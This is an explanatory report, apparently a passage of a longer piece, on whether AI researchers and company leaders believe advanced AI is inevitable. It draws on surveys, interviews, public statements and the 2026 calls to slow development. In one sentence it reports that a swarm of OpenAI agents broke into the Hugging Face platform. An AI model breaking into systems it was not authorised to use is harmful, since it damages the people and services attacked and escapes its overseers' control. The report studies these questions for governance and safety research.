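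The wording of the AI Impacts questions partly explains the gap. Grace and colleagues wanted forecasts of what will be technically possible, so they told respondents to ignore whether a company would choose to build a given system. When they asked how good or bad the results would be, they told respondents to assume that human-level AI will exist. These instructions suit a forecasting survey, but they exclude the choices that a fatalist thinks are useless. The median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, a 5 per cent chance. Like Amodei's and Legg's estimates, this figure measures only the level of risk.

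AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its 2023 results are still the latest it has published. Grace wrote in July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon", in reply to a question in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025).

### Staff at the frontier companies

No published survey of staff at frontier companies appears to include a question about whether they think AGI is inevitable. AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer an anonymous questionnaire. It covers the concerns they might raise, what stops them from speaking up, how they judge a concern and whom they can tell. AIWI has promised a report.

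*The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with the group's founder, gives some results of the group's earlier survey of company insiders. Most did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, and about half doubted they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. Such doubt could explain Brandt's silence at the release meeting without any fatalism.

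Other surveys that included AI companies asked different questions. In GovAI's *New Survey*, 51 of 92 experts at AI companies, universities and civil society groups rated 50 statements about what companies developing AGI should do. The company questionnaire in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers whistleblowing policies, outside testing and safety teams, but companies answer it as organisations, so it does not cover what individual employees believe.

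In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that each company faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support tools for pacing development across the industry. People who thought nobody could control the pace are unlikely to have signed. But the number of signatures doesn't show what share of staff agree, because nobody counted those who read the statement and disagreed, or those who agreed but saw no point in signing.

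*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese AI experts on what the risks are and how best to address them. Such a survey could also ask each expert whether companies in the other country would slow down if companies in their own country did. Comparing the answers with the other side's own intentions would show whether either side misjudges the other. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of researchers who work on language technology, similarly asked people to predict their colleagues' answers as well as give their own.

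A company could also ask its own staff whether their objections could delay a release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees when it judged whether a model could do the work of its entry-level researchers. Adding a question about objections to such a survey would take little extra effort. Employees might be wary of telling their employer that their objections could not delay a release, so an outside group that promised anonymity would probably get franker answers, though from fewer people.

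## Interviews with AI developers

Interviewers have talked at length with a few of the staff at frontier AI companies whom surveys missed. Interviews let people explain their reasons, which can help show whether someone who calls AI inevitable is making a forecast, an excuse or a joke. But interviews take time, so the samples are small, and participants are nearly always volunteers.

### Doubts about fixed limits

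*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about AI that could take over AI research. Severin Field also ran the survey that asked 111 experts when to build AGI. The team invited 182 people, whom they found through published papers, conference workshops and personal contacts. At the time of the interviews, in August and September 2025, seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the other five worked at other companies or non-profits.

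Twenty of the 25 interviewees ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it would make other dangers worse, and 17 feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Yet they were divided over red lines, limits that should trigger a drastic response from developers or governments if anyone crosses them. Even supporters of red lines saw problems with putting them into practice.

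Most of the reasons interviewees gave for doubting the strictest remedy had little to do with fatalism, though people who doubt it while seeing a grave danger can sound fatalistic. A forecaster argued that the more concrete a limit is, the less it captures the danger that worries people, which would be a problem even if every company wanted to comply. A former employee of a frontier AI company worried that a limit set too early would hold back useful work, while one set too late would be useless. A current employee, who sounded more confident in AI than despairing about it, thought that AI might pass a near-term threshold without much happening, and that a ban could do harm by blocking progress.

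The doubts about enforcement are closer to a belief in inevitability. A researcher at a frontier company said it would be "a nightmare" to verify that everyone was following the rules, and others thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. These people may well expect someone to cheat, but better inspection could change that expectation. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* seem to want better inspection tried.

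The alternatives people proposed are better evidence of what they believed. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that almost all participants favoured measures based on transparency, such as making companies report how far they have automated their research, but their results count only five who clearly preferred transparency to fixed red lines. These five often raised transparency themselves. Reports improve safety only if someone acts on them, so people who want them presumably expect that someone will. These five therefore doubted red lines as a policy, not out of fatalism. The others are harder to judge, because some may have seen no remedy and some may have talked about something else. Staff may also prefer transparency because writing a report costs their company much less than halting its research.

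Three people expressed something close to the belief that rivals will soon build powerful AI anyway. They doubted that a company could keep an advance to itself for long, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and other researchers make the same discoveries. But seven people said the government might step in if a company kept powerful AI to itself. One frontier employee expected the FBI to raid the company, so this person did not think AI companies were beyond anyone's control.

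All the participants from frontier companies said they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI that improves itself. One was impressed that the company's leaders raised their own worries and encouraged staff to think about them. Academics were more likely to describe the subject as awkward, and one said people who brought it up risked ridicule as a "crackpot". So if Brandt, the engineer who stopped arguing for longer tests, works at a company like these, a taboo on discussing danger probably isn't the reason, although asking for two more weeks before a release is harder than discussing what AI might do in three years.

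Field and colleagues' 14 main questions covered people's motivation, possible remedies and a treaty to stop AI from improving itself without human approval. None of them covered whether a participant's own work, or restraint by the participant's company alone, would change anything.

### Deepfake developers who expected to change nothing

The people who say most clearly that their own part makes no difference have never built frontier AI. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed 11 people involved with an open-source program for making deepfakes, videos that replace one person's likeness with another's. Anyone could read, copy and change the program's code. The researchers chose the project because its leaders had taken an unusually public stand on ethics, and one of those leaders posted the interview invitation in the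 project's chat room. The 11 were all men, with a median of two years' experience with AI, and included developers, moderators and users.

They knew people used this technology to do harm. In 2019, researchers had found that 96 per cent of online deepfakes were pornography made without the consent of the people shown.

Many of the 11 interviewees thought that deepfakes would keep improving whatever they did, because the original face-swapping code was already widely available, and that stopping their own work would only "delay" this. One said "this genie's out of the bottle", the same image that William Dally of Nvidia used in the Senate hearings described in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. Another said that nothing could stop "the steam engine that is progress". A project leader, talking about a probable attempt to influence an election with the program, said the culprits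 would otherwise have used another app. He applied the same replacement argument to himself, saying that this sort of thing would have come about "whether or not I participated".

The developers gave other reasons for not taking responsibility. One compared the project to a paint manufacturer, whom nobody blames for an offensive painting. Others pointed to the software licence, which lets anyone use the code for any purpose. Widder and colleagues note that the project's leaders had chosen to make it open source, so the lack of control they described was partly their own doing.

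Even so, these developers had not given up on preventing harm. The leaders published a statement that the software was only for ethical uses. They banned discussion of sexual material from their forums and refused technical help to anyone trying to make pornography. One leader said he couldn't stop people from using the software in ways he disagreed with, but he could discourage them.

The leaders did less when a precaution would have affected the software itself. They discussed a filter to block pornography and a watermark to identify fakes, but decided against both because a skilled programmer could easily remove them. They also feared that users would move to an unmoderated copy of the program. One participant thought a restriction would still "stop a lot of people", because most people who want to make such videos care only about the result and don't know how the program works. If he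 was right, the leaders were too fatalistic, because they treated a safeguard that some people could defeat as though it would stop nobody. Another leader sometimes came across signs of pornographic use in crash reports. He tried not to read those details, because he wanted to keep using the reports to improve the software.

The developers took what precautions they did partly out of conscience and partly because of outside pressure. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub, which hosted the code, had put it behind a login page. One leader said the public statements were a response to these restrictions, and that GitHub had required a code of conduct before it would remove the login page. Outside pressure can therefore make people more careful even if they think the technology is unstoppable.

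Most frontier companies have more control than these developers did, because they run their models on their own servers and can block requests there. One of the 11 developers made the same point about deepfake apps that run on a company's servers. The excuse that anyone can remove a safeguard is much stronger for a company that lets people download its model's weights.

Developers' opinions are an unreliable guide to their practices. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI. All six said it would be useful for their organisation to consider ethics, but that their development practices did not do so. One, who worked on medical software, explained that strict regulations already covered much of the ethics, so the team thought about it even less. That team may have been more careful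 than one that often discussed ethics but had no rules to follow.

### Machine-learning researchers in 2022

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, an interviewer asked 97 machine-learning researchers about advanced AI and its risks. Ninety-two had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences the year before, and the other five were recruited through recommendations. About two-thirds worked only in universities and just over a fifth only in industry. Many were doctoral students. These researchers represented the field better than the later interviewees did, but their answers reveal little about frontier companies.

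Three-quarters of the researchers interviewed said at some point that people would eventually build AGI. That is well above the 51 per cent who called it inevitable in the later University College London survey, but the interviewer had asked a weaker question. He or she typically described a world that kept investing money and talent in AI, and asked whether this would ever produce general systems. A person could say yes and still think that governments could stop the investment. Most of these researchers also weren't describing an imminent race. Only about a third of those who expected AGI thought it might come within 50 years, and 40 per cent gave a range of 50 to 200 years. Some gave more than one answer.

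The interviews also covered why people did not work on alignment. Of the 55 people who answered, 13 (24 per cent) were potentially interested in working on it. This share probably overstates interest in the whole group, because the interviewer tended to skip the question with people who had rejected the arguments for worrying. If everyone who did not answer had said no, the share would be 13 per cent.

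Some of those who weren't interested in alignment felt it was not their problem, because they had other priorities and skills. This could be diffusion of responsibility or ordinary specialisation, as when a heart surgeon leaves malaria research to others. Others said they wouldn't be a good fit because they weren't at the forefront of alignment research. This is closer to the belief that one's own part makes no difference, which may have been true for a doctoral student in another field.

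Interviewees also gave reasons that were closer to optimism than to fatalism. Some thought that researchers would solve alignment in the normal course of developing AI, or that tests would catch any problems before release. Such confidence could reduce safety work as much as despair could.

Five or six months after the interview, 51 per cent of respondents said it had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to take new action at work. Some may have done nothing before because they had never thought much about the problem, rather than because they had given up on it. But there was no comparison group, and some respondents may have exaggerated the effect out of politeness to the interviewer.

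### Off-the-record talk at frontier companies

Jasmine Sun, a journalist in San Francisco, has asked staff at frontier AI companies why they keep building something they think may do great harm. In a June 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, she described hour-long, off-the-record talks with researchers at these companies, both friends and strangers.

Sun more often heard optimistic answers. Many researchers acknowledged risks but thought AI could end disease and make goods so cheap that nobody would need to work. She also found "a pretty broad sense of techno-determinism", a belief that someone will build AGI and then superintelligence whatever happens. She summed up the mood as "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." She described a worried Anthropic employee who reasons that OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on if Anthropic stopped. This employee hopes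 to make the technology safer from the inside and thinks they might as well make some money too. Sun was describing a type of person in her own words, so her example doesn't show that any one researcher gave all of these reasons.

The reasons in Sun's example imply different beliefs. Someone who stays to make AI safer must believe that their work affects how it turns out, so they can't be fatalistic about safety. Someone who stays for the money needn't believe this, and is more like the people who took 10 euros because they thought the mice would die anyway. An interviewer could distinguish the two by asking whether they would accept a lower salary to move to safety work.

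Sun also asked what the researchers would tell an ordinary 17-year-old about preparing for the future. Almost all of them said they had no idea, because they expected AI to take so many jobs. These answers don't necessarily show resignation about other people's futures, because someone with no advice for a teenager may still think that help is possible. Sun says that many AI researchers she knows in San Francisco are enthusiastic about a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

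Zershaaneh Qureshi, who conducted the interview, wondered whether people who say such things are mostly posturing. Sun agreed that there was a good deal of exaggeration. She thinks talk of a "permanent underclass" of everyone who fails to get rich before AI takes the jobs is largely an edgy joke. But she thinks the joke affects behaviour, because young workers have told her they sought jobs at AI companies for fear of ending up in that class. She also says most people who work on making models more capable care whether those models are aligned. So deterministic talk and concern for safety can both be common in the same companies.

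In a comment on *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, an OpenAI employee wrote that people at the company generally lack strong beliefs about where their work is going, and that for most "their job is just a job". Someone who has never considered whether their work makes a difference is not a fatalist, but may be no more careful than one. The employee added that many people who fear human extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who care a lot often become stressed and quit. If that is right, interviews with current staff will miss some of the most worried people.

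Journalists have reached more insiders than researchers have. Intelligibberish (2026), a blog, reports that Karen Hao interviewed about 90 current or former OpenAI employees and executives for her book *Empire of AI*. Some described their colleagues' beliefs in voices "quivering with fear". Their fear suggests that they thought the danger was high, but not that they had stopped trying to reduce it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly think they can't safely slow the race by themselves, and are urging governments and rivals to impose restraint. Their pessimism doesn't extend to what companies and governments could do together.

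Researchers have also studied related groups and questions. Field and colleagues cite two earlier sets of interviews, one with eight researchers and one with five, mainly about how soon AI could automate AI research and what might slow it down. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues that followed the AI safety community, not the staff of frontier companies, through its forums and prize competitions.

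### How often each belief appears

| Meaning | Where it appears | Closest thing to a count |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will build it at some time | The 2022 interviews; Sun's talks | 75% of 97 researchers |
| Someone will build it soon, whatever my company does | Sun's talks; Widder and colleagues, about deepfakes | "Many" of 11 deepfake developers and users |
| My own part makes no difference | Widder and colleagues; Sun's talks, less clearly | One project leader who said it outright |
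| It will turn out badly whatever anyone does | No clear case | None; 20 of Field and colleagues' 25 saw a grave risk, but many proposed or discussed remedies |
| I have stopped trying | No clear case; the leader who ignored signs of pornography in crash reports comes closest | None |

The belief that someone will eventually build advanced AI is by far the most common in these interviews, and it has the least bearing on safety decisions. The belief that things will go badly whatever anyone does would do the most damage, but it hardly appears. This is mildly reassuring, because Sun asked people why they carried on and would probably have heard more despair if it were widespread at frontier companies.

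Interviewers seldom gave people a good opportunity to express fatalism. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) asked 17 AI safety experts to imagine that their community had prevented a catastrophe, and to say what it had done. This question is a sensible way to collect ideas, but its premise rules out the answer that nothing would have worked. People who have stopped trying may also be less willing to be interviewed about solutions.

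### Why these interviews can't give a percentage

Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, of whom 20 considered automated AI research one of the gravest risks. The share of all invitees who held that view could be anywhere from 11 per cent, if none of the 157 who did not take part held it, to 97 per cent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the interviews can't show where in that range the true share falls. The team also looked for people who had worked on the subject or might have thought deeply about it, so the invitees were not a random sample.

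Seven frontier employees would be too small a sample even if the team had picked them at random. A belief held by one in ten staff would be missing from all seven interviews nearly half the time, and even one held by one in three would be missing about 6 per cent of the time.

Counts of what people mentioned are even harder to interpret. McLean warns that respondents who didn't express a view didn't necessarily disagree with it, because not every subject came up in every conversation. Three people told Field and colleagues that companies can't keep secrets, but many of the other 22 may have agreed without saying so. The counts also depend on someone's judgment of what qualifies as expressing a view. Field alone identified the themes in those transcripts, and the team used Anthropic's Claude to sort people's positions for the charts. In the 2022 interviews, one person did most of the sorting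 and nobody checked all of it.

Anonymity probably makes people franker, but it prevents readers from checking whether the accounts overlap. Field and colleagues found ten participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and Sun talked to friends and acquaintances, so the same researcher could appear in both and be mistaken for two independent sources. Readers also cannot tell whether the people Sun describes work on safety, on products or on the most advanced models, which matters because their beliefs would affect different decisions in each role.

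Second-hand accounts also give striking remarks more prominence than ordinary ones. Sun recalled someone at a conference workshop whose main worry about a world with AGI was that humans would still be in charge: "what if the monkeys are still running the show?" She said such views were niche and not common inside AI companies. Yet Qureshi's written summary opens with that remark, ahead of the optimism Sun heard far more often.

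## What company leaders and employees say in public

Public statements come with names and dates, so readers can compare what the same person said at different times, which they can't do with anonymous interviews. But the head of an AI company speaks to investors, regulators, rivals and staff all at once, so what they say in public is better evidence of what they wanted those audiences to hear than of what they believe.

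### Statements from 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. Hinton applied this replacement argument only to the past. He evidently thought speaking out might help, because he had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. The excuse is weaker for him than for most engineers, because he kept working on neural networks through years when few others did.

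The same month, Altman and two colleagues explained on OpenAI's blog why superintelligence would be hard to stop. They said the benefits were enormous, the cost was falling, more organisations were building it every year, and it was "inherently part of the technological path we are on". Stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. The first three reasons are evidence about incentives. The fourth is technological determinism and adds little, since it is more or less a restatement of the claim that the technology is coming. Yet they concluded that "we have to get it right", which assumes that people can affect the result. They also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI's capabilities grow each year.

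*The Power of Inevitability* (Nieborg, Karppi and boyd, 2025) quotes this post in a study of 44 texts by or about OpenAI, including podcasts, testimony and leaked emails. It concludes that AI's inevitability is less a fact than "an object of desire", and that OpenAI uses it to present itself as AGI's creator and gatekeeper. The paper has a better example of this than the 2023 post. In January 2025, OpenAI wrote that $175 billion was waiting to be invested in AI projects, and would flow to projects backed by China if the United States didn't attract it. This is the replacement argument applied to money, some of which OpenAI could hope to receive. Still, a study of texts can show that a company benefits from a claim, but not that its leaders disbelieve it.

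Musk's record is harder to interpret. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking every AI company to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and a few months later he announced a company, xAI, to build them. By 2025 he was saying that AI was happening with or without him. He may have wanted a joint halt, failed to get one and decided that he might as well compete, or he may have wanted his rivals to pause while he caught up.

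In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech at a conference in Berkeley, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) said that he saw no technical obstacles to AI's progress and was "deeply afraid". But he expected progress only "as long as we give it the resources it needs". In Chrysippus's terms, powerful AI is then "confatal" with the money that companies spend on it. Clark was optimistic, but not certain, that AI could be made safe, and he urged the public to force companies like his own to publish what they know about AI's effects on jobs and about systems that misbehave.

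### What senators heard

Industry witnesses have also made these arguments to US senators. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* covers six hearings in which 21 witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony. It argues that the industry presented AI as unavoidable, and that this led senators such as Blumenthal to dismiss a pause.

The quotations support the first claim better than the second. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". William Dally of Nvidia used the same image only at the third hearing, and Blumenthal had dismissed a pause at the second, so neither senator can have got the idea from Dally's testimony. They could have got it from Altman, who testified at the first hearing, but the study acknowledges that he never explicitly called AI inevitable. He described a choice between giving people time to get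 used to AI and building it in secret before "dropping it on the world all at once". He may have left out the option of not building it because he believed someone would, but the head of an AI company might leave that option out whatever he believed.

Some witnesses who took AI's arrival for granted still supported regulation. At the same hearing, Altman proposed a government agency to license the most capable models, while Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. The study finds it contradictory that industry representatives described AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that strict rules would stall it. Both claims could be true if AI is unstoppable worldwide but can be stalled in the United States, since strict American rules might drive development abroad.

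The study presents passages chosen as representative and does not count how many witnesses or senators held each view. It is good evidence that both senators and people in the industry talked this way, but it can't show that the idea stopped Congress from passing a law.

### Amodei on whether anyone can stop AI

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei made the fullest case by a company leader that nobody can stop AI. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that AI had probably been inevitable since people invented the transistor, or arguably since they learned to control fire. If one company held back, he argued, others would build it "nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could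 enforce an agreement.

The claim about the transistor is irrelevant to any decision a company faces now. The word "nearly" in the claim about other companies implies that one company's restraint would cause some delay. The claim about authoritarian countries is the most important, because companies in democracies could in principle reach an agreement or obey a law.

Amodei did think a "slight moderation" was possible. If democracies denied authoritarian countries advanced chips and the machines that make them, they could hold those countries back for a few years and use some of that time to build AI more carefully. The moderation could be more than slight. For example, if chip controls increased the democracies' lead from one year to three, they could spend two extra years on safety and still be a year ahead.

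Amodei was more pessimistic about politics, writing that American policymakers had largely rejected even these measures because AI can earn trillions of dollars a year. Quartz took the essay to mean that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. Amodei's wording was milder. He called it "very difficult" for civilisation to restrain AI, and he proposed many defences, including better data on job losses and higher taxes on the rich.

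The table sorts the leaders' statements up to this point by the five things that people may mean when they call AI inevitable.

| Meaning | Who came closest to it |
|---|---|
| Someone will build it at some time | Altman and colleagues, May 2023; Clark, October 2025, if the money continues; Amodei, January 2026 |
| Someone will build it soon, whatever my company does | Musk, June 2025; Amodei, January 2026 |
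| My own part makes no difference | Hinton, May 2023, about his past work |
| It will turn out badly whatever anyone does | Nobody |
| I have stopped trying | Nobody, though Musk in 2025 had partly reconciled himself to a bad outcome |

The empty rows are only weak evidence that no leader holds these views, because a chief executive who thought disaster was certain would have trouble raising money after saying so.

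### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic said it expected to hold back if the other leading developers did the same "in a verifiable manner", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. That would require both the United States and China to take part, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai.

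Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July Hassabis suggested an industry-funded, federally overseen standards body to test models before release. Reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become binding. On 27 July, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing. The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared at about the same time.

*Pacing the Frontier* asked only for tools to pace AI, not for anyone to slow down yet, so a person could sign it while thinking the current speed was fine. Amodei, Clark and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI all signed. Of the 1,134 signatories on a copy from 28 July, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Nearly a quarter withheld their names, which suggests that some thought signing could harm them.

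Some signatories explained their reasons in personal comments. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described a "deadly race" in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and concluded that survival depends on coordination. Gao holds a strong form of the belief that rivals won't stop, but draws the opposite conclusion from a fatalist. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government became involved. Even a company that won't stop alone can take steps like this.

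Altman said on 29 July that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In early September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer", Axios reported.

### A researcher who quit and two who stayed

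On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced he was quitting Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

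Coxon asked researchers at AI companies whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or "call for different conditions". He clearly suspected that a belief in inevitability keeps some of his former colleagues quiet. But he put this as a question, and his account of Anthropic describes a different belief, that the company will build AI more safely than anyone else. People who believe this must think it matters a great deal who builds AI.

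Two Anthropic employees agreed with parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, stressed that he was not writing on Anthropic's behalf. He wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that senior employees are more worried than junior ones.

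Marks gave two reasons, fear of worse competitors and commercial pressure. The first is the "better us than them" argument, which would lose its force if those competitors stopped or became careful. Commercial pressure might remain, because investors would still want a better product. If Marks is right about seniority, worry is greatest among the people with the most power to delay a release, and the belief that one's own part makes no difference is least likely to be true of them.

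Neither Hubinger nor Marks described the outcome as settled. Both continued to work on AI safety and neither stayed quiet, so it is unlikely that they stay at Anthropic out of resignation.

### Whether the leaders changed their minds

Five days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Altman and Musk backed him the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*), and Hassabis also supported the call. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals* noted how soon it followed Coxon's departure, but Amodei gave other reasons. He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the swarm of OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face had persuaded him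 that a more capable swarm could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months.

In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His position changed more on some questions than on others.

| | January | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping AI | "Fundamentally untenable" | Not proposed; training would continue | "Infeasible and undesirable" |
| Slowing down in democracies | Slightly, using time gained through chip controls | Necessary, through common limits on the pace | Necessary, through legislation |
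| Agreement with authoritarian countries | No way to persuade them to stop | Worth attempting, as far as possible | Worth pursuing with China, while keeping chip controls |
| What one company can do | Little, since others would build AI nearly as fast | Let outside evaluators work inside the company | The same, plus first steps towards the proposed law |

Amodei changed his mind about joint action between January and September. In January he objected even to a slowdown by all the democracies' companies together, because authoritarian countries would keep going. By September he wanted those same companies to slow down together. The change was smaller than the contrast in tone suggests, because in his January essay he already wanted democracies to use part of their lead to work on safety.

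He wrote that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that an extra year or two would now be far more useful. This explains why he came to want a slowdown, but not why he dropped his January objection that one wouldn't work, since more danger doesn't by itself make China more likely to cooperate. His November essay offers a better explanation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises it as saying that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

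The November essay also contains the clearest rejection of fatalism by any company leader. Amodei criticised people who see building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argued that the size of the risk depends on how developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Taken literally, that promise applies whatever rivals do, but outsiders would find it hard to tell when the company had reached that conclusion.

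The other leaders' public positions changed less. Altman's 2023 post had already raised the idea of an agreed limit on the rate of progress, and Musk had signed a call for everyone to pause. Their public position throughout can fairly be summarized as being willing to slow down only if others did too. Hassabis's proposal for a standards body also relied on rules for the whole industry.

### Belief, reassurance, lobbying or a request

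The best evidence that leaders believe what they say about rivals is an email Altman sent Musk in May 2015, months before OpenAI existed and before Altman had its staff to reassure or AI laws to oppose. He wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman still had a reason to make the argument, because he was trying to interest a rich man in a new project. But the email counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's suspicion that people invented this justification only after OpenAI began.

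If the claim that others would build AI nearly as fast mainly serves to comfort staff, leaders should repeat it when staff are wavering. Coxon's departure was such a moment, and Amodei did not respond by repeating it. But calling for a slowdown could also comfort employees, by letting them think that their company is trying to end the race it is in. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, so the company has a practical interest in what its staff think of it. A researcher could compare what leaders tell their staff with what they tell outsiders. If leaders sound much surer inside the company that rivals will never slow down, they are probably saying it partly to reassure staff.

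Critics have accused the companies of using inevitability to avoid regulation and, more recently, of wanting too much regulation. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar and still a White House adviser, made the second accusation. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told the two companies to slow down if they wished, but to ask for nothing in return. He wanted to discipline AI companies through product liability, which lets people sue over harm from a faulty product, rather than through a system of government approval. Amodei replied in November that AI needs both. Liability alone is a weak deterrent against the worst disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and nobody could sue after an extinction.

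Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is meant to control. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, took the calls for limits in early December as a sign that the builders "don't trust themselves, or each other". Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted them and added that the companies might simply want to block new competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and doubted that the industry should police itself.

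Amodei's plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one. If every American company had to wait, they would probably stay in roughly the same order, which would suit the leader. But Moonshot, a Chinese company that an American law might not bind, was only about three months behind in early December. A two- or three-month wait could therefore use up much of the American lead, which makes the plan a risky way to protect a market position unless chip controls also hold China back. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted convenient rules would be more likely to ask for the opposite.

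The timing of Anthropic's June statement is also ambiguous. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that it came just days after the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and that sceptics saw it as business strategy. Investors may be impressed to hear that a company's products are dangerously powerful, but they should worry when it talks about halting them. The sceptics will have a better case if Anthropic stops mentioning a slowdown once investors have bought the shares. Noah Giansiracusa, one of the sceptics, gave a slowdown "zero chance" and said Musk would never agree to one. Musk's support for Amodei three months later doesn't refute Giansiracusa, because endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out.

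If the leaders are sincerely asking for coordination, one would expect them to take the steps that don't require it. Their record so far is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training to investigate their own incidents, without waiting for rivals. But on 28 August, nine days before Pachocki published his warning about scaling at full speed, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, and sometimes doesn't.

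A company's decision about outside evaluators shows more clearly than its decision about a pause whether competition is what holds it back. Evaluators need not slow a company down much, so a leader who backs a joint slowdown but keeps them out can't easily blame the competition. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators on its own in September and had begun working with them by November. Evaluators would also help rivals check on one another before any wider agreement.

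## Company safety rules that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both included expectations about rivals in their safety frameworks, the published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards or a halt. Frameworks are better evidence than speeches because they set conditions, so outsiders can later check whether those conditions were met and how the company responded. A belief about rivals changed a decision only if the company would have decided differently had it expected them to be careful. Otherwise, the company is only using the belief to explain its decision.

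### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical level. OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

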